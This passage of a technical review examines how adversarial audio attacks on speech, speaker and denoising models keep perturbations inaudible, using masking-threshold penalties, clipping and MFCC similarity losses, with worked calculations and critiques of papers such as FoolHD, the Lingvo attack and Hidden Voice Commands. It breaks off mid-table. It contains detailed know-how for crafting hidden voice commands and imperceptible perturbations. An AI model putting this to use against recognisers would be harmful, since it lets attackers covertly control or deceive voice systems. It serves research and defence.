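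Gradient scaling has remained in use since the Kaldi work. *Imperio* (2019) combined it with simulated room echoes to attack the same type of recogniser through the air. Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann (2025), in *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*, applied it to models that remove background noise from speech. They used Φ̂ without the fixed factor Ĥ to control where the perturbation's energy went, and added a limit on its total energy. After every step, if the L2 norm of δ exceeded the limit ε, they multiplied the perturbation by ε / ‖δ‖₂. They could change the sentence produced by models that predict clean speech directly, but diffusion models, which build their output from random noise, were harder to manipulate.

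### Penalising the excess

*Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* put the threshold into the loss. Its target was Lingvo, a recogniser in which one network encodes the whole recording and another writes out the text piece by piece. The attack minimises

ℓ_net(f(x + δ), t) + α · ℓ_θ(x, δ)

The first term is the recogniser's own loss, and the weight α determines how much the masking threshold counts. The masking term is a hinge loss, which is zero up to a limit and rises in a straight line beyond it:

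ℓ_θ = (1 / K) · Σ max(p̄_δ(k) − θ(k), 0)

Here p̄_δ(k) is the level of the perturbation in bin k, θ(k) is the threshold, and K is the number of bins, which is 1,025 for a frame of 2,048 samples. For the three bins in the table above, the calculation is

- bin A: max(45 − 52, 0) = 0
- bin B: max(30 − 25, 0) = 5
- bin C: max(12 − 15, 0) = 0

and the loss is 5 / 3 = 1.7 dB. This is the same number as φ, because the hinge loss and the intended version of φ are the same formula. The Kaldi attack measures the excess afterwards, whereas the Lingvo attack tries to reduce it during the search.

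Lowering bin B reduces the penalty, but changing bins A and C does not. The search can raise bin A by 7 dB and bin C by 3 dB without increasing the penalty, so it can make up for the energy it removes from bin B by adding energy elsewhere. A successful perturbation can therefore have more energy than one that an L2 penalty would produce.

An appendix gives a version of the loss that uses power instead of decibels, because the logarithms could make the optimisation unstable. The same bins are over the threshold in both versions, but the excess is weighted very differently, as this calculation for single bins shows.

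| Threshold | Perturbation | Penalty in decibels | Penalty in power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 20 dB | 20 | 99 |
| 25 dB | 30 dB | 5 | 684 |
| 60 dB | 65 dB | 5 | about 2,160,000 |

The power version penalizes an excess of 5 dB about 3,000 times as heavily at a threshold of 60 dB as at 25 dB. It also penalizes a perturbation 20 dB over the threshold in a near-silent bin less than one 5 dB over in a moderately loud bin. The penalty therefore acts mostly on loud passages and comparatively weakly on faint noise in the pauses. The decibel version matches hearing better, because whether a listener detects a masked sound depends on its ratio to the masker.

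### Two stages and a moving weight

The Lingvo attack first looks for a small perturbation that fools the recogniser, and only then uses this loss to try to hide it. Minimising the masking term directly proved difficult when nothing limited the perturbation's size, because the search had to fool the recogniser and push a very large signal under the threshold at the same time.

In the first stage, α is zero and a max-norm limit ε keeps every sample of δ small. The limit starts at 2,000, about 6 per cent of the largest value a 16-bit sample can take. At each of 1,000 iterations, the program moves every sample of δ by a fixed amount in the direction that lowers the recogniser's loss, then clips any that exceed the limit. Every ten iterations, it checks whether the transcript matches the target. If it does, the program lowers ε to the current peak of δ, if that is smaller, and then reduces ε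 by 20 per cent.

The second stage starts from the first stage's result, removes the max-norm limit and minimises the full loss for 4,000 iterations. The weight α starts at 0.05. Every 20 iterations, the program multiplies α by 1.2 if the attack succeeds, and every 50 iterations, it multiplies α by 0.8 if the attack fails. It checks for failure less often to give the search time to recover after an increase. Ten increases in a row multiply α by about six, so it soon reaches the level where the masking term begins to make the attack fail, then moves up and down around that level.

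With an adaptive weight, the attacker doesn't have to find a suitable α for each recording, but the attack has no fixed standard of audibility. When the target phrase is hard to embed in a particular recording, α stays low and more of the perturbation remains above the masking threshold.

To make examples that also survive playback in a simulated room, the attack passes x + δ through a randomly chosen room at each step before computing the recogniser's loss. The masking term still uses the original recording and perturbation, without the echo, which avoids computing a new threshold for every room. A room filters both sounds in the same way, so the difference between them should stay about the same. This is only approximate, because it relies on most of the echo falling within one analysis frame and because the threshold in quiet doesn't change with the room.

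Wang, Guo and Xie (2020), in *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbations for Targeted Attack in Speaker Recognition*, applied the procedure to a system that identifies speakers. The target is one label for the whole recording, so there is no timing to choose. They kept the hinge loss, the two stages and the starting weight of 0.05, but replaced the speech recogniser's loss with the cross-entropy for the target speaker.

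The second stage succeeded more often than the first, at 94 to 98 per cent compared with 71 to 74, even though it added a constraint. This is probably because the first stage tightens its limit after every success, so many recordings finish that stage at a limit where the attack no longer works. The second stage removes that limit. The perturbations also had more energy after the second stage, which is consistent with a loss that does not penalise energy below the masking threshold.

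### A single loss from the start

Ettenhofer and colleagues dropped the first stage. Their attack on a model from the SpeechBrain toolkit minimises the recogniser's loss and a masking penalty together from the first iteration, and caps the size of δ throughout. They also scale the penalty by the square root of a reference length divided by the length of the recording, so that the same starting weight suits short and long clips. Their threshold treats noisy and tonal maskers separately, so δ can be louder around noisy sounds than in the Lingvo attack before the penalty applies.

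They changed the rule for α as well. The Lingvo attack looks at a single iteration when it checks for success, so one lucky or unlucky transcript can change the weight. Ettenhofer and colleagues count consecutive results instead. They raise α by a factor of 1.1 after a run of successes and lower it after 100 failures in a row, but never below its starting value of 0.3. (Their description of the method gives 20 successes as the requirement for an increase, and their list of settings gives 15.)

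Without simulated rooms, the single loop found a working perturbation for 95.5 per cent of recordings and target phrases, about the same as an otherwise similar attack with an L2 penalty. A separate first stage is therefore not essential. However, the researchers chose a starting weight small enough for the attack to succeed on any recording, so the early iterations behave much like the first stage of the Lingvo attack. With simulated rooms, the search failed more often, and they concluded that a single step struggles to handle success and robustness together.

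The paper describes the penalty as the mean of any values above the threshold, but doesn't specify whether bins below the threshold count in the average. If they don't, the penalty can rise when the perturbation gets quieter. Suppose one bin is over the threshold by 10 dB and another by 1 dB, so the mean excess is 5.5 dB. Bringing the second bin under the threshold removes it from the average, and the penalty rises to 10 dB. Averaging over all bins avoids this.

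### Charging for all energy, at different prices

Szurley and Kolter attacked DeepSpeech with a penalty that has no free zone below the threshold. They multiply the perturbation's power in each bin by a weight that falls as the threshold rises,

w(k) = 10^(−β · θ(k))

and add up the results. The constant β was 0.06 in their experiments. With β = 0.1, the weighted value would be the ratio of the perturbation's power to the threshold's. A value of 0.06 makes the weights differ less between well-masked and poorly masked bins.

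If the perturbation and the threshold share a decibel scale, the penalties for bins A, B and C are 24, 32 and 2. Bin A is 7 dB below its threshold and bin B is 5 dB above, but their penalties are similar because bin A has over 30 times the power. A hinge loss would penalize only bin B. The weighted penalty favors reducing energy in every bin, which provides some protection if the threshold is too high, but it doesn't mark the level at which a sound is supposed to become audible.

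This form has the advantage of being quadratic. The weights and the Fourier transform are fixed, so Szurley and Kolter combine them into one matrix G for each frame and write that frame's penalty as δᵀGδ. The search can then work directly on the samples, with no logarithms and no new Fourier transform of δ at each iteration. They present this as a remedy for the instability of the earlier methods.

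The total loss is α times the recogniser's loss plus (1 − α) times the penalty, under a limit on the L2 norm of δ. A higher α therefore gives masking less weight, the reverse of its effect in the Lingvo attack. For the attack without masking, the paper's text correctly gives α = 1. Its results table gives α = 0, which must be a slip, since that would remove the recogniser's loss from the formula.

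### Clipping to the threshold

A third approach leaves the loss unchanged and corrects the perturbation after every step. In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) take the STFT of δ and lower any bin above its threshold to that threshold, without changing its phase. In the example, bin B would drop from 30 to 25 dB and the other two bins would not change.

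Schwarzer and colleagues first lowered all the thresholds by 12 dB, because listeners in earlier studies had detected perturbations designed with the usual ones. This is equivalent to a λ of −12 dB, compared with the +20 dB common in the Kaldi work, a difference of 32 dB or a factor of about 1,600 in power. The tasks were not equally hard, though, because the Kaldi attack had to produce a particular sentence, while Schwarzer and colleagues mainly wanted to make four noise-removal models output unintelligible speech. Schwarzer and colleagues also tried an approach related to the Lingvo penalty, but it performed worse than clipping.

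Clipping becomes much harder when the attack has to work after being played in a room. The threshold then applies to the perturbation as filtered by the room, and no simple formula gives the δ whose filtered version lies just under the threshold. Schwarzer and colleagues had to find it by approximately inverting the filter, by running a separate gradient search, or by combining the two.

### Why some bins stay over

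Neither gradient scaling nor a penalty guarantees that every bin ends up below the threshold. With gradient scaling, a factor of zero stops the search from changing a bin at all, so the search can't directly lower a bin that is already over the threshold. The factor also doesn't limit the step size, so a bin 3 dB below the threshold can jump past it in one iteration.

The Kaldi results show that this happens in practice. If the perturbations had stayed within the thresholds, φ would have been zero. Even with λ = 0, perturbations in speech had an average φ of 3.1 dB after 500 iterations and 3.6 dB after 1,000. The extra iterations also raised φ at every other allowance tested.

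A penalty can bring a bin back down, but it competes with the recogniser's loss. The search will leave some excess in place if removing it would raise the recogniser's loss by more than it lowers the penalty. A mean penalty is also barely affected by the worst bin. A ten-second recording has about 317,000 bins with the settings of the Lingvo attack, so a single bin 30 dB over the threshold adds only 0.0001 dB to the average. The penalty would be the same if every bin were over by 0.0001 dB, which nobody would hear. The decibel version of the loss also has the same slope for every bin over the threshold, so taking a decibel off a large excess lowers the penalty no more than taking a decibel off a small one.

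*Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) uses a penalty that is more sensitive to large violations. It subtracts the threshold from the perturbation's spectrogram, sets negative values to zero as before, and takes the L2 norm of the result. A single bin 20 dB over the threshold then gives a penalty of 20, while twenty bins that are each 1 dB over give a penalty of 4.5 in total, even though the mean is the same in both cases. Some methods still use the mean. *E2E-VGuard* (2025), for example, adds perturbations to recordings to protect voices from cloning, and combines the mean hinge loss with an L2 constraint on the whole perturbation.

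Bins and frames overlap, which causes a further problem for every method that works on the grid, because an attacker cannot set each bin independently. The Hann window makes a steady tone at the centre of one bin also appear in the two neighbouring bins, 6 dB weaker. This is usually harmless, since the threshold changes little over 7.8 Hz.

Leakage between frames matters more, because speech can go from a loud vowel to near silence within a few hundredths of a second. In the Lingvo attack, each frame shares samples with the three frames before it and the three after. If a perturbation is a short tone with the shape of one frame's window, the overlap between windows determines its level in the neighbouring frames.

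| Distance from the frame | Level of the tone |
|---|---|
| 1 frame (32 ms) | 3.6 dB lower |
| 2 frames (64 ms) | 15.6 dB lower |
| 3 frames (96 ms) | 42.5 dB lower |

Suppose a word starts just after the middle of a frame and raises the threshold in that frame to 52 dB. A 45 dB component of the perturbation is below the threshold there. But the same component also appears at about 29 dB two frames earlier, in a frame that ends before the word begins. If the threshold in that earlier frame is 15 dB, the component exceeds it by 14 dB.

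A penalty measures this excess at the next iteration and can reduce it, though this somewhat weakens the attack in the louder frame. Gradient scaling can block the gradient from the earlier frame, but each sample's update sums the gradients from every frame that contains it, so the louder frame can keep adding energy to the samples they share. Clipping has a related weakness. The program has to convert the clipped grid back into a single waveform, and overlapping frames that it clipped by different amounts now have different values for the samples they share. The rebuilt waveform combines these values, and its STFT can exceed the threshold again in places. A margin such as the 12 dB that Schwarzer and colleagues subtracted can absorb some of this error.

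## How is MFCC similarity used as a perceptual constraint, and what does it miss?

Some attacks compute MFCCs for the original and altered recordings and penalise differences between the two sets of coefficients, whereas a masking threshold limits the perturbation itself. Engineers designed MFCCs with human hearing in mind, but recordings with similar coefficients can still sound different because MFCCs leave out some of what people can hear.

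### Computing the coefficients

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *HASP*, describe the usual steps and settings. (HASP is a system that adds noise to a phone user's speech to stop eavesdropping software from transcribing it.)

1. **Boost the high frequencies.** The program subtracts about 0.97 times the previous sample from each sample. Speech is weaker at high frequencies, and this evens out the spectrum.
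2. **Cut the signal into frames.** As in an STFT, the frames overlap and fade in and out. Each lasts 20 to 40 milliseconds.
3. **Take the power spectrum.** A Fourier transform gives a complex number for each frequency, and the program keeps only its squared magnitude.
4. **Apply the mel filters.** The mel scale, like the Bark scale, stretches low frequencies and compresses high ones. A common formula, with f in hertz, is mel(f) = 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f / 700). The program places L overlapping triangular filters at equal steps on this scale, typically 13 to 26 of them, and adds up the power that falls within each. The result is one energy, E(l), per filter.
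5. **Take the logarithm** of each energy.
6. **Apply a cosine transform.** c(n) = a(n) · Σ log E(l) · cos(πn(l − ½) / L), where the sum runs over the filters and a(n) is a scaling constant.

The equations printed in *HASP* go straight from step 4 to step 6, but the logarithm is a standard part of the calculation.

The first coefficient, c(0), is proportional to the average log energy, so it reflects the frame's overall level. The next, c(1), measures the tilt of the spectrum, or how much stronger the low frequencies are than the high ones. Later coefficients describe finer and finer ripples in the spectrum. Programs often keep only the first dozen or so coefficients, and some replace c(0) with a separate measure of the frame's energy.

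The mel filters and the logarithm approximate human hearing. The filters widen towards high frequencies, as the ear's critical bands do, and the logarithm turns equal ratios of power into equal steps, which is roughly how people hear loudness. The cosine transform has no counterpart in the ear. Neighbouring filters overlap and give similar outputs, and the transform makes these less correlated, so statistical models can handle them more easily.

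### What the coefficients leave out

Step 3 discards phase, which determines how the frequencies in a frame line up in time. Reversing the samples within a frame changes only the phases, so the frame's MFCCs stay almost the same. *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues, 2019) lists "time domain inversion" among its methods for garbling commands that speech systems still accept.

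Step 4 discards differences within a filter. With 26 filters covering frequencies up to 4 kHz, two neighbouring filters are centred at about 3,100 and 3,380 Hz. A steady tone at 3,240 Hz produces nearly the same outputs as a pair of tones at 3,190 and 3,290 Hz, each with half the power. The pair beats 100 times a second, so a listener would hear a rough buzz instead of a clear tone.

The same step blurs the harmonics of a voice. A filter near 1 kHz is about 250 Hz wide, so it covers two or three harmonics of a 100 Hz voice, and the filter's output contains little information about their exact positions. A whisper has no harmonics, yet its MFCCs can resemble those of ordinary speech with the same smoothed spectrum. Dropping the later coefficients in step 6 smooths the spectrum further.

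A four-second clip at 8,000 samples per second has 32,000 samples but, with 400 frames and 29 coefficients per frame, only 11,600 MFCC coefficients. An attacker who holds every coefficient fixed can therefore still change the samples in at least 20,400 independent directions. Some of these changes are inaudible, but others are obvious.

### How FoolHD uses the coefficients

*FoolHD* (Shamsabadi, Teixeira and colleagues, 2020) built an MFCC comparison into a white-box attack on speaker identification. It adapted a method from steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary file. The original method uses a neural network to hide one recording inside another. FoolHD's network instead learns a perturbation that changes which speaker the model identifies.

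The attack works on the modified discrete cosine transform (MDCT) of the recording. Unlike the STFT, the MDCT gives real numbers that encode magnitude and phase together. The earlier method handled magnitude and phase separately, which caused errors when it rebuilt the sound. FoolHD's network is an autoencoder. A three-layer encoder turns the MDCT into an internal representation, and a four-layer decoder uses this representation and the original MDCT to produce an altered MDCT. The program then rescales the output to match the input's mean and standard deviation.

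Training minimises the sum of two terms. The perceptual term compares the MFCC vectors of the original and altered recordings, f(t) and f′(t), one frame at a time:

L_P = Σ (1 − f(t) · f′(t) / (‖f(t)‖ ‖f′(t)‖))

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The penalty for a frame is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. The adversarial term uses the model's raw speaker scores. In the untargeted attack, it is the true speaker's score minus the highest score of any other speaker, so it is negative once the attack succeeds. In the targeted attack, it is the highest score of any other speaker minus the target speaker's score.

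The program optimises the network separately for each recording, with 500 iterations for an untargeted attack and 1,000 for a targeted one. It keeps the version with the lowest perceptual term among those that fool the model.

Shamsabadi and colleagues tested the attack on 250 speakers, half women and half men, from VoxCeleb, a collection of recorded speech. They used ten four-second segments per speaker, sampled at 8 kHz. The model was an x-vector network, which condenses a recording into a description of the voice. It identified the original speakers with 98.3 per cent accuracy.

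The FoolHD paper compares its attack with a variant that replaces the MFCC term with the mean square error between the original and adversarial waveforms, and with two standard attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every sample by the same amount in one step, in whichever direction helps the attack. The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats this in smaller steps. Both had a max-norm limit of 0.004, meaning that no sample could change by more than that amount, which is about 131 on the 16-bit scale if the largest possible sample is 1. The JND score in the table is a distance computed by a neural network trained on people's judgements of how similar two clips sound. It is 0 for identical clips and about 5 for speech compared with noise.

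| Attack | Success rate | PESQ (higher is better) | JND (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoolHD, untargeted | 99.6% | 4.37 | 0.97 |
| FoolHD, targeted | 99.2% | 4.30 | 1.20 |
| FoolHD with mean square error | 99.9% | 1.44 | 2.93 |
| FGSM | 63.6% | 3.21 | 1.29 |
| BIM | 100% | 3.36 | 1.05 |

The full title of the paper calls the perturbations "highly imperceptible", but the researchers ran no listening test, and the size of FoolHD's advantage differs between their two metrics. On PESQ, FoolHD scores a full point higher than BIM, and its scores vary very little between clips. On JND, the gap is only 0.08, while each attack's scores have a standard deviation of about 0.8. PESQ compares spectra on a hearing-based frequency scale, much as MFCCs do, so it may favour an attack that minimises an MFCC difference.

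BIM's PESQ score also depends on the limit of 0.004. BIM succeeded on every clip at that limit, so a lower one might have worked for most of them and produced quieter perturbations. *Symmetric Saliency-based Adversarial Attack To Speaker Identification* (Yao, Liang and colleagues, 2022) tested several limits in targeted attacks on a different model. Lowering BIM's limit from 0.005 to 0.002 reduced its success rate from 99.4 to 90.2 per cent and raised the SNR by about 7 dB. A fair comparison with FoolHD would also need to test BIM at several limits.

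### A better measure or a stronger penalty?

Replacing the mean square error with the MFCC term raised PESQ from 1.44 to 4.37, which Shamsabadi and colleagues attribute to their perceptual loss. But FoolHD adds its two loss terms without a weight, so the units of the perceptual term determine how strongly it constrains the attack. The replacement therefore changed both the similarity measure and the strength of the constraint.

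The MFCC term sums a value between 0 and 2 for each frame, so it can reach 800 in a 400-frame clip. The mean square error is an average over the whole clip and tends to be tiny. If samples run from −1 to 1 and the speech has a root-mean-square level of 0.1, noise as strong as the speech adds only 0.01 to the loss. The speaker scores are likely to differ by whole units, so a clearer misidentification could lower the loss far more than the added noise would raise it. A PESQ of 1.44 is about what one would expect from an almost unconstrained attack.

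A weight of 1,000 or 10,000 on the mean square error might have closed much of the gap, or very little of it. To find out, the researchers would have had to vary the weight for both measures and compare clips at equal success rates, preferably by having listeners judge them.

The unweighted sum also makes the constraint depend on the recording's length. A clip twice as long has twice as many frames in the perceptual term, while the adversarial term still compares two scores.

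### What the angle ignores

Shamsabadi and colleagues chose cosine similarity because they thought Euclidean distance reflects simple differences in energy, while cosine similarity reflects the structure of the spectrum. This reasoning has problems whether or not the vectors include the energy coefficient, c(0).

Turning up the volume multiplies every filter's energy by the same factor, which adds the same constant to every log energy. That constant affects only c(0), because the cosines used to compute each of the other coefficients sum to zero across the filters. If the program leaves out c(0), volume affects neither Euclidean distance nor cosine similarity, so cosine similarity has no advantage. If it includes c(0), a change in volume alters the vector's direction, so both measures change, though cosine similarity changes only slightly.

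Multiplying the whole MFCC vector by a positive constant leaves the cosine unchanged, but it alters the shape of the spectrum, not just the volume. Doubling every coefficient doubles every log energy and therefore squares the energies. Two filters with energies of 1,000 and 10, which are 20 dB apart, would then have energies of 1,000,000 and 100, which are 40 dB apart. The peaks of the spectrum stand out twice as far in decibels, while the perceptual term is still zero. If the vector has no c(0), the average level stays the same, but the differences between filters still double.

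The table shows the size of these effects for a frame with the coefficients (50, 4, 3), where 50 is c(0) and all later coefficients are zero. The calculation uses 26 filters, natural logarithms and an orthonormal cosine transform. The last column gives the root-mean-square difference between the two smoothed spectra in decibels, ignoring overall level.

| Change to the frame | New coefficients | Cosine loss with c(0) | Cosine loss without c(0) | Difference in spectral shape |
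|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume up by 8.5 dB | (60, 4, 3) | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 dB |
| All coefficients doubled | (100, 8, 6) | 0 | 0 | 4.3 dB |
| Peaks and tilt reduced to a tenth | (50, 0.4, 0.3) | 0.004 | 0 | 3.8 dB |
| Tilt reversed | (50, −4, 3) | 0.013 | 1.28 | 6.8 dB |

The last row describes a frame whose lowest frequencies drop by almost 10 dB while its highest rise by the same amount, roughly like turning the bass down and the treble up. With c(0) in the vector, the cosine is 0.987 and the loss is close to zero, because the 50 dominates both vectors and they point in nearly the same direction despite differences in the other two numbers. Without c(0), the loss is about 100 times as large.

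Leaving out c(0) therefore fixes the problem with tilt but not with scaling. It also means that a frame could lose nearly all its spectral shape, as in the third row, without any penalty. The description of FoolHD doesn't specify whether its perceptual term includes an energy coefficient.

If it does, an attack could reverse the tilt of all 400 frames in a clip for a total penalty of about 5. The search would accept this change if it improved the difference between the speaker scores by more than 5. FoolHD's rescaling step keeps the energy of the whole clip roughly constant, which rules out a simple change of volume, but individual frames can still get louder or quieter, and the shape of the spectrum can still change.

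Including c(0) also makes the cosine similarity between two recordings depend on the scale a program uses for sample values. Values between −1 and 1 are 32,768 times smaller than the same values on the 16-bit scale, which changes c(0) by about 106 in the example.

A Euclidean distance on the coefficients avoids the scaling problem. Researchers who build speech synthesisers often use a version known as mel-cepstral distortion:

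MCD = (10 / ln 10) · √(2 · Σ (c(n) − c′(n))²)

Researchers normally leave c(0) out of the sum, and they average the result over all frames. If the coefficients are scaled as this formula assumes, the MCD of a frame equals the value in the last column of the table. It measures the change in every row except the first, where only the volume differs. The earlier steps discard phase and the detail within each filter, so no distance computed from MFCCs, including MCD, can measure differences in them.

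### Similar features, unrecognisable speech

*Cocaine Noodles* (Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) computed the MFCCs of a spoken command with coarse settings, then inverted the calculation to produce a sound. The coefficients don't fully determine the sound, so the program filled in the rest with noise. The result kept roughly what the recogniser used but lost much of what people use to understand speech.

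Every garbled command they selected worked on an Android phone 30 centimetres from the loudspeakers. They then paid people online to transcribe the commands, and divided the number of wrong speech sounds (phonemes) in each transcript by the number in the command. For the original "OK Google", the median error rate was 0, and more than 95 per cent of listeners understood it perfectly. For the garbled version, the median was 1, or about as many errors as the phrase has sounds. The gap was smaller for longer commands, where context helped. Listeners also found "facebook.com" easier to guess than the less popular "xkcd.com".

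Two of the researchers listened to about 500 candidates each and picked 105. They then narrowed the list further, favoring commands that online listeners found hard to understand. The chosen sounds were therefore not typical of sounds with matching features. The experiment shows that sounds like these exist, but not how common they are.

Carlini and colleagues repeated the approach in *Hidden Voice Commands*. Across three commands, listeners understood 81 per cent of the normal versions and 41 per cent of the garbled ones, while phones recognised 85 per cent of the normal versions and 60 per cent of the garbled ones. Garbling reduced listeners' comprehension of "turn on airplane mode" from 69 to 24 per cent, but they understood the garbled "call 911" slightly more often than the normal one, even though the researchers had judged it unintelligible before the test.

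Knowing the text can make a garbled command much easier to understand. Abdullah and colleagues withhold the text on their demonstration page because they say the audio becomes understandable immediately once a listener knows it. The attacker always knows the text, so they can't reliably judge by ear whether other people will or won't understand the command. The transcription results also apply only to people who don't know what to expect.

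Carlini and colleagues also attacked CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser whose parameters they knew. They first used gradient descent to minimise the squared distance between a sound's MFCCs and the target MFCCs. In each new frame, the search could adjust 160 samples to match 13 coefficients. The results were no better than the garbled commands they had made without knowing the system.

Their most striking result came from a different method, in which they looked for any features that would lead Sphinx through the right sequence of internal states, instead of aiming for particular MFCCs. They also shortened each speech sound to about four frames, when a person might take a dozen. Only one of the listeners' 377 transcripts had the same meaning as the command, compared with 74 per cent for normal speech. This near-total failure is therefore evidence about how Sphinx handles timing and alternative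 features, not about sounds with closely matching MFCCs.

The garbled commands show that similar MFCCs do not guarantee similar sound. Even the "call 911" example shows this, because people understood the words but would hardly have mistaken the garbled recording for the original.

The garbled commands don't show that FoolHD's perturbations are audible. Those commands were reconstructed from MFCCs alone, with noise replacing everything else, whereas FoolHD's decoder receives the complete MDCT of the original recording. The inversion studies also used coarse MFCC settings that Vaidya and colleagues had chosen to remove as much information as possible.

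### When the attacked model takes the same features

FoolHD's speaker model takes 29 MFCCs and an energy measure for each frame as input, so the perceptual term discourages changes to the same numbers that the attack has to change. If a Euclidean distance on all the model's inputs were zero, the model would receive the original input and identify the same speaker. The attack can therefore succeed only through changes that the penalty still allows.

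An attack could fool the model while keeping the cosine loss low by making small changes in many frames, or by making changes that the cosine underestimates. The second kind could be more effective because the model subtracts a running average from each coefficient before the features reach the network. Suppose the average around a frame is (50, 1, 3). A frame of (50, 4, 3) then reaches the network as (0, 3, 0). If the attack reverses the tilt in that one frame, changing it to (50, −4, 3), the network receives (0, −5, 0), which points the opposite way. The cosine loss between the two frames before subtraction is only 0.013. Shamsabadi and colleagues don't report how far the coefficients moved or which ones changed, so it isn't clear how much FoolHD relies on this.

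The 99.6 per cent success rate under the MFCC penalty shows that shifts in the features can change the speaker model's output while keeping the cosine loss low, but it doesn't show that people are insensitive to those shifts.

An MFCC penalty probably does less to limit audible changes when the attacked model doesn't use MFCCs itself. If the model does use them, a phase change that leaves every MFCC the same affects neither the speaker scores nor the penalty, so the search gains nothing by making it. A model that takes the raw waveform can respond to phase and to fine detail within a filter, so the search could put much of the perturbation into changes that leave the MFCC penalty at zero.

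HASP did the opposite of FoolHD by deliberately pushing the MFCCs towards zero to damage the transcript, and it used rules about hearing to limit the noise. Xu and colleagues reduced the noise between 200 Hz and 5 kHz, where they considered the ear most sensitive, and concentrated it around the loudest tenth of the frequency components. The attack was untargeted, so a high word error rate against the correct text means success. After ten iterations, the rate was 84.6 per cent on the 2018 version of DeepSpeech. Without further changes, the altered speech also caused error rates of 51 to 78 per cent on six other recognisers, including Google's, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the widespread use of MFCCs at the time. They claim that the hearing rules reduced audible noise by 42 per cent, but they report no listening test.

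### Cepstral losses in voice anonymisation

The frame-by-frame cosine loss is still in use, although not always on MFCCs. *Any-to-any Speaker Attribute Perturbation for Asynchronous Voice Anonymization* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses adversarial perturbations to protect privacy, aiming to stop machines from identifying a speaker while people still hear the same voice. The paper cites FoolHD as the source of its perceptual loss but computes the loss on log mel energies, the output of step 5, without the cosine transform.

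Leaving out the transform doesn't change the loss if the transform preserves lengths and keeps every coefficient. Such a transform is a rotation, which keeps the angle between two vectors the same, so the loss is identical to one on a full set of MFCCs with c(0) included and has the same weakness. Suppose the log energies in a frame have an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, which is about 4.3 dB. Turning the spectrum upside down around its average, so that every peak becomes an equally deep valley, gives a cosine of 0.98 with the original. Subtracting each frame's average first would remove this problem, but not the one with scaling.

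Chen and colleagues improved on FoolHD's loss by averaging the cosine over frames instead of summing it, and by giving it a fixed weight of 0.5, so the balance between the attack and the penalty no longer depends on the length of the recording. Their network also changes only the STFT magnitudes and reuses the original phases, which prevents the attack from scrambling the phase directly. But the speaker model they attacked takes log mel energies as input, so the attack and the penalty still conflict.

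The anonymised speech had an average PESQ of 4.03 on VoxCeleb recordings and between 3.75 and 3.88 on two other collections. On the attacked model, the equal error rate (the rate at which false acceptances and false rejections are equally common) rose from 1.5 to 46.8 per cent, close to guessing. On four models that had not been attacked, it was between 7 and 37 per cent.

The study also included a listening test, in which fifteen people heard pairs of recordings from ten speakers and rated how similar the voices were from 1 to 5. Anonymised speech scored 4.28 against the original, while an original recording paired with itself scored only 4.30. Two attacks without a perceptual loss of this kind had comparable scores. The test suggests that people still recognise the voice, as intended, but a listener could hear added noise clearly and still give a high rating.

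Other attacks on speaker identification don't use a cepstral loss. Yao and colleagues, for example, penalised changes to the waveform and reported SNR. They classed FoolHD among the methods that need a computationally intensive search for every recording.

### MFCC similarity and masking thresholds compared

An MFCC distance partly resembles masking because it uses the logarithm of each filter's energy, so the effect of a perturbation depends on its level relative to the original sound in that filter. If noise is 20 dB weaker than the speech in a filter and uncorrelated with it, the log energy rises by only 0.04 dB. If the two are equally strong, it rises by 3 dB. The same noise therefore changes the MFCCs less under a loud vowel than in a pause, a difference that an SNR averaged over the whole clip doesn't capture.

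A masking threshold applies to the perturbation as a separate sound, while an MFCC distance compares simplified versions of the full original and perturbed recordings. The two methods can give opposite results, as these examples show.

| Change to the recording | Perturbation against a masking threshold | Difference in MFCCs | Likely effect on a listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every sample changes sign | 6 dB louder than the original, so far above the threshold | none | usually inaudible |
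| The samples within each frame play backwards | often as loud as the speech, so far above the threshold | small | garbled speech |
| Noise at −5 dB in a pause with a background of −20 dB | below the threshold in quiet | up to 15 dB in a filter's log energy | inaudible |
| Hiss 15 dB below a steady whistle in the same critical band | below the threshold if the model's tonal rule applies | about 0.1 dB | probably audible |

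In the first row, the MFCC distance matches what listeners hear, and the masking threshold is far too strict. Changing the sign of every sample produces a perturbation twice the size of the original signal, but people can rarely hear the difference. The opposite happens in the second row, where reversing the samples within each frame can make speech unintelligible but hardly changes the coefficients. Overlapping frames complicate this case, because samples reversed within one frame fall partly in the next, and MFCCs can also be sensitive to how the frames line up.

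In the third row, the MFCC calculation is too strict for very quiet passages. It has no absolute reference such as the threshold in quiet, so it treats a change between two inaudible levels like any other. In the last row, both methods fail. The simplified psychoacoustic model uses too small a margin when a tone masks noise, and MFCCs don't distinguish tones from noise.

MFCCs also lack a spreading function. Their overlapping filters spread energy slightly to each side, but by the same amount however loud the sound is. A loud low-pitched sound can mask a weak one several critical bands above it, yet an MFCC distance still counts the weak sound in full. This makes the constraint too strict and may rule out perturbations that masking would hide.

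Shamsabadi and colleagues didn't test the two approaches on the same recordings in *FoolHD* because the code for the masking attack by Wang, Guo and Xie wasn't available. The paper quotes that attack's best PESQ as 4.23, with a success rate of about 73 per cent, and presents this as a trade-off that FoolHD avoids. However, that rate is in line with the attack's first stage, which doesn't use masking. The second stage uses masking and succeeded much more often.

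## How much attack strength does inaudibility cost?

Hiding a perturbation can make an attack fail more often or take longer, and some of the sound may still exceed the masking threshold. The success rate measures only how often the attack works. An attack that succeeds every time may have run ten times as long as another, or exceeded the threshold wherever success required it.

### Tightening the allowance

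Schönherr and colleagues measured the loss in attack strength by tightening the threshold allowance λ step by step in their 2018 attack on Kaldi. They fed the files straight to the recogniser, used one target sentence for all 72 speech clips and ran 500 iterations. In the table, the word error rate (WER) is measured between Kaldi's transcript and the attacker's sentence, so 0 is complete success. φ is the average excess over the masking threshold.

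| Allowance (λ) | WER against the target | φ |
|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 2.14% | 10.11 dB |
| 50 dB | 6.96% | 6.67 dB |
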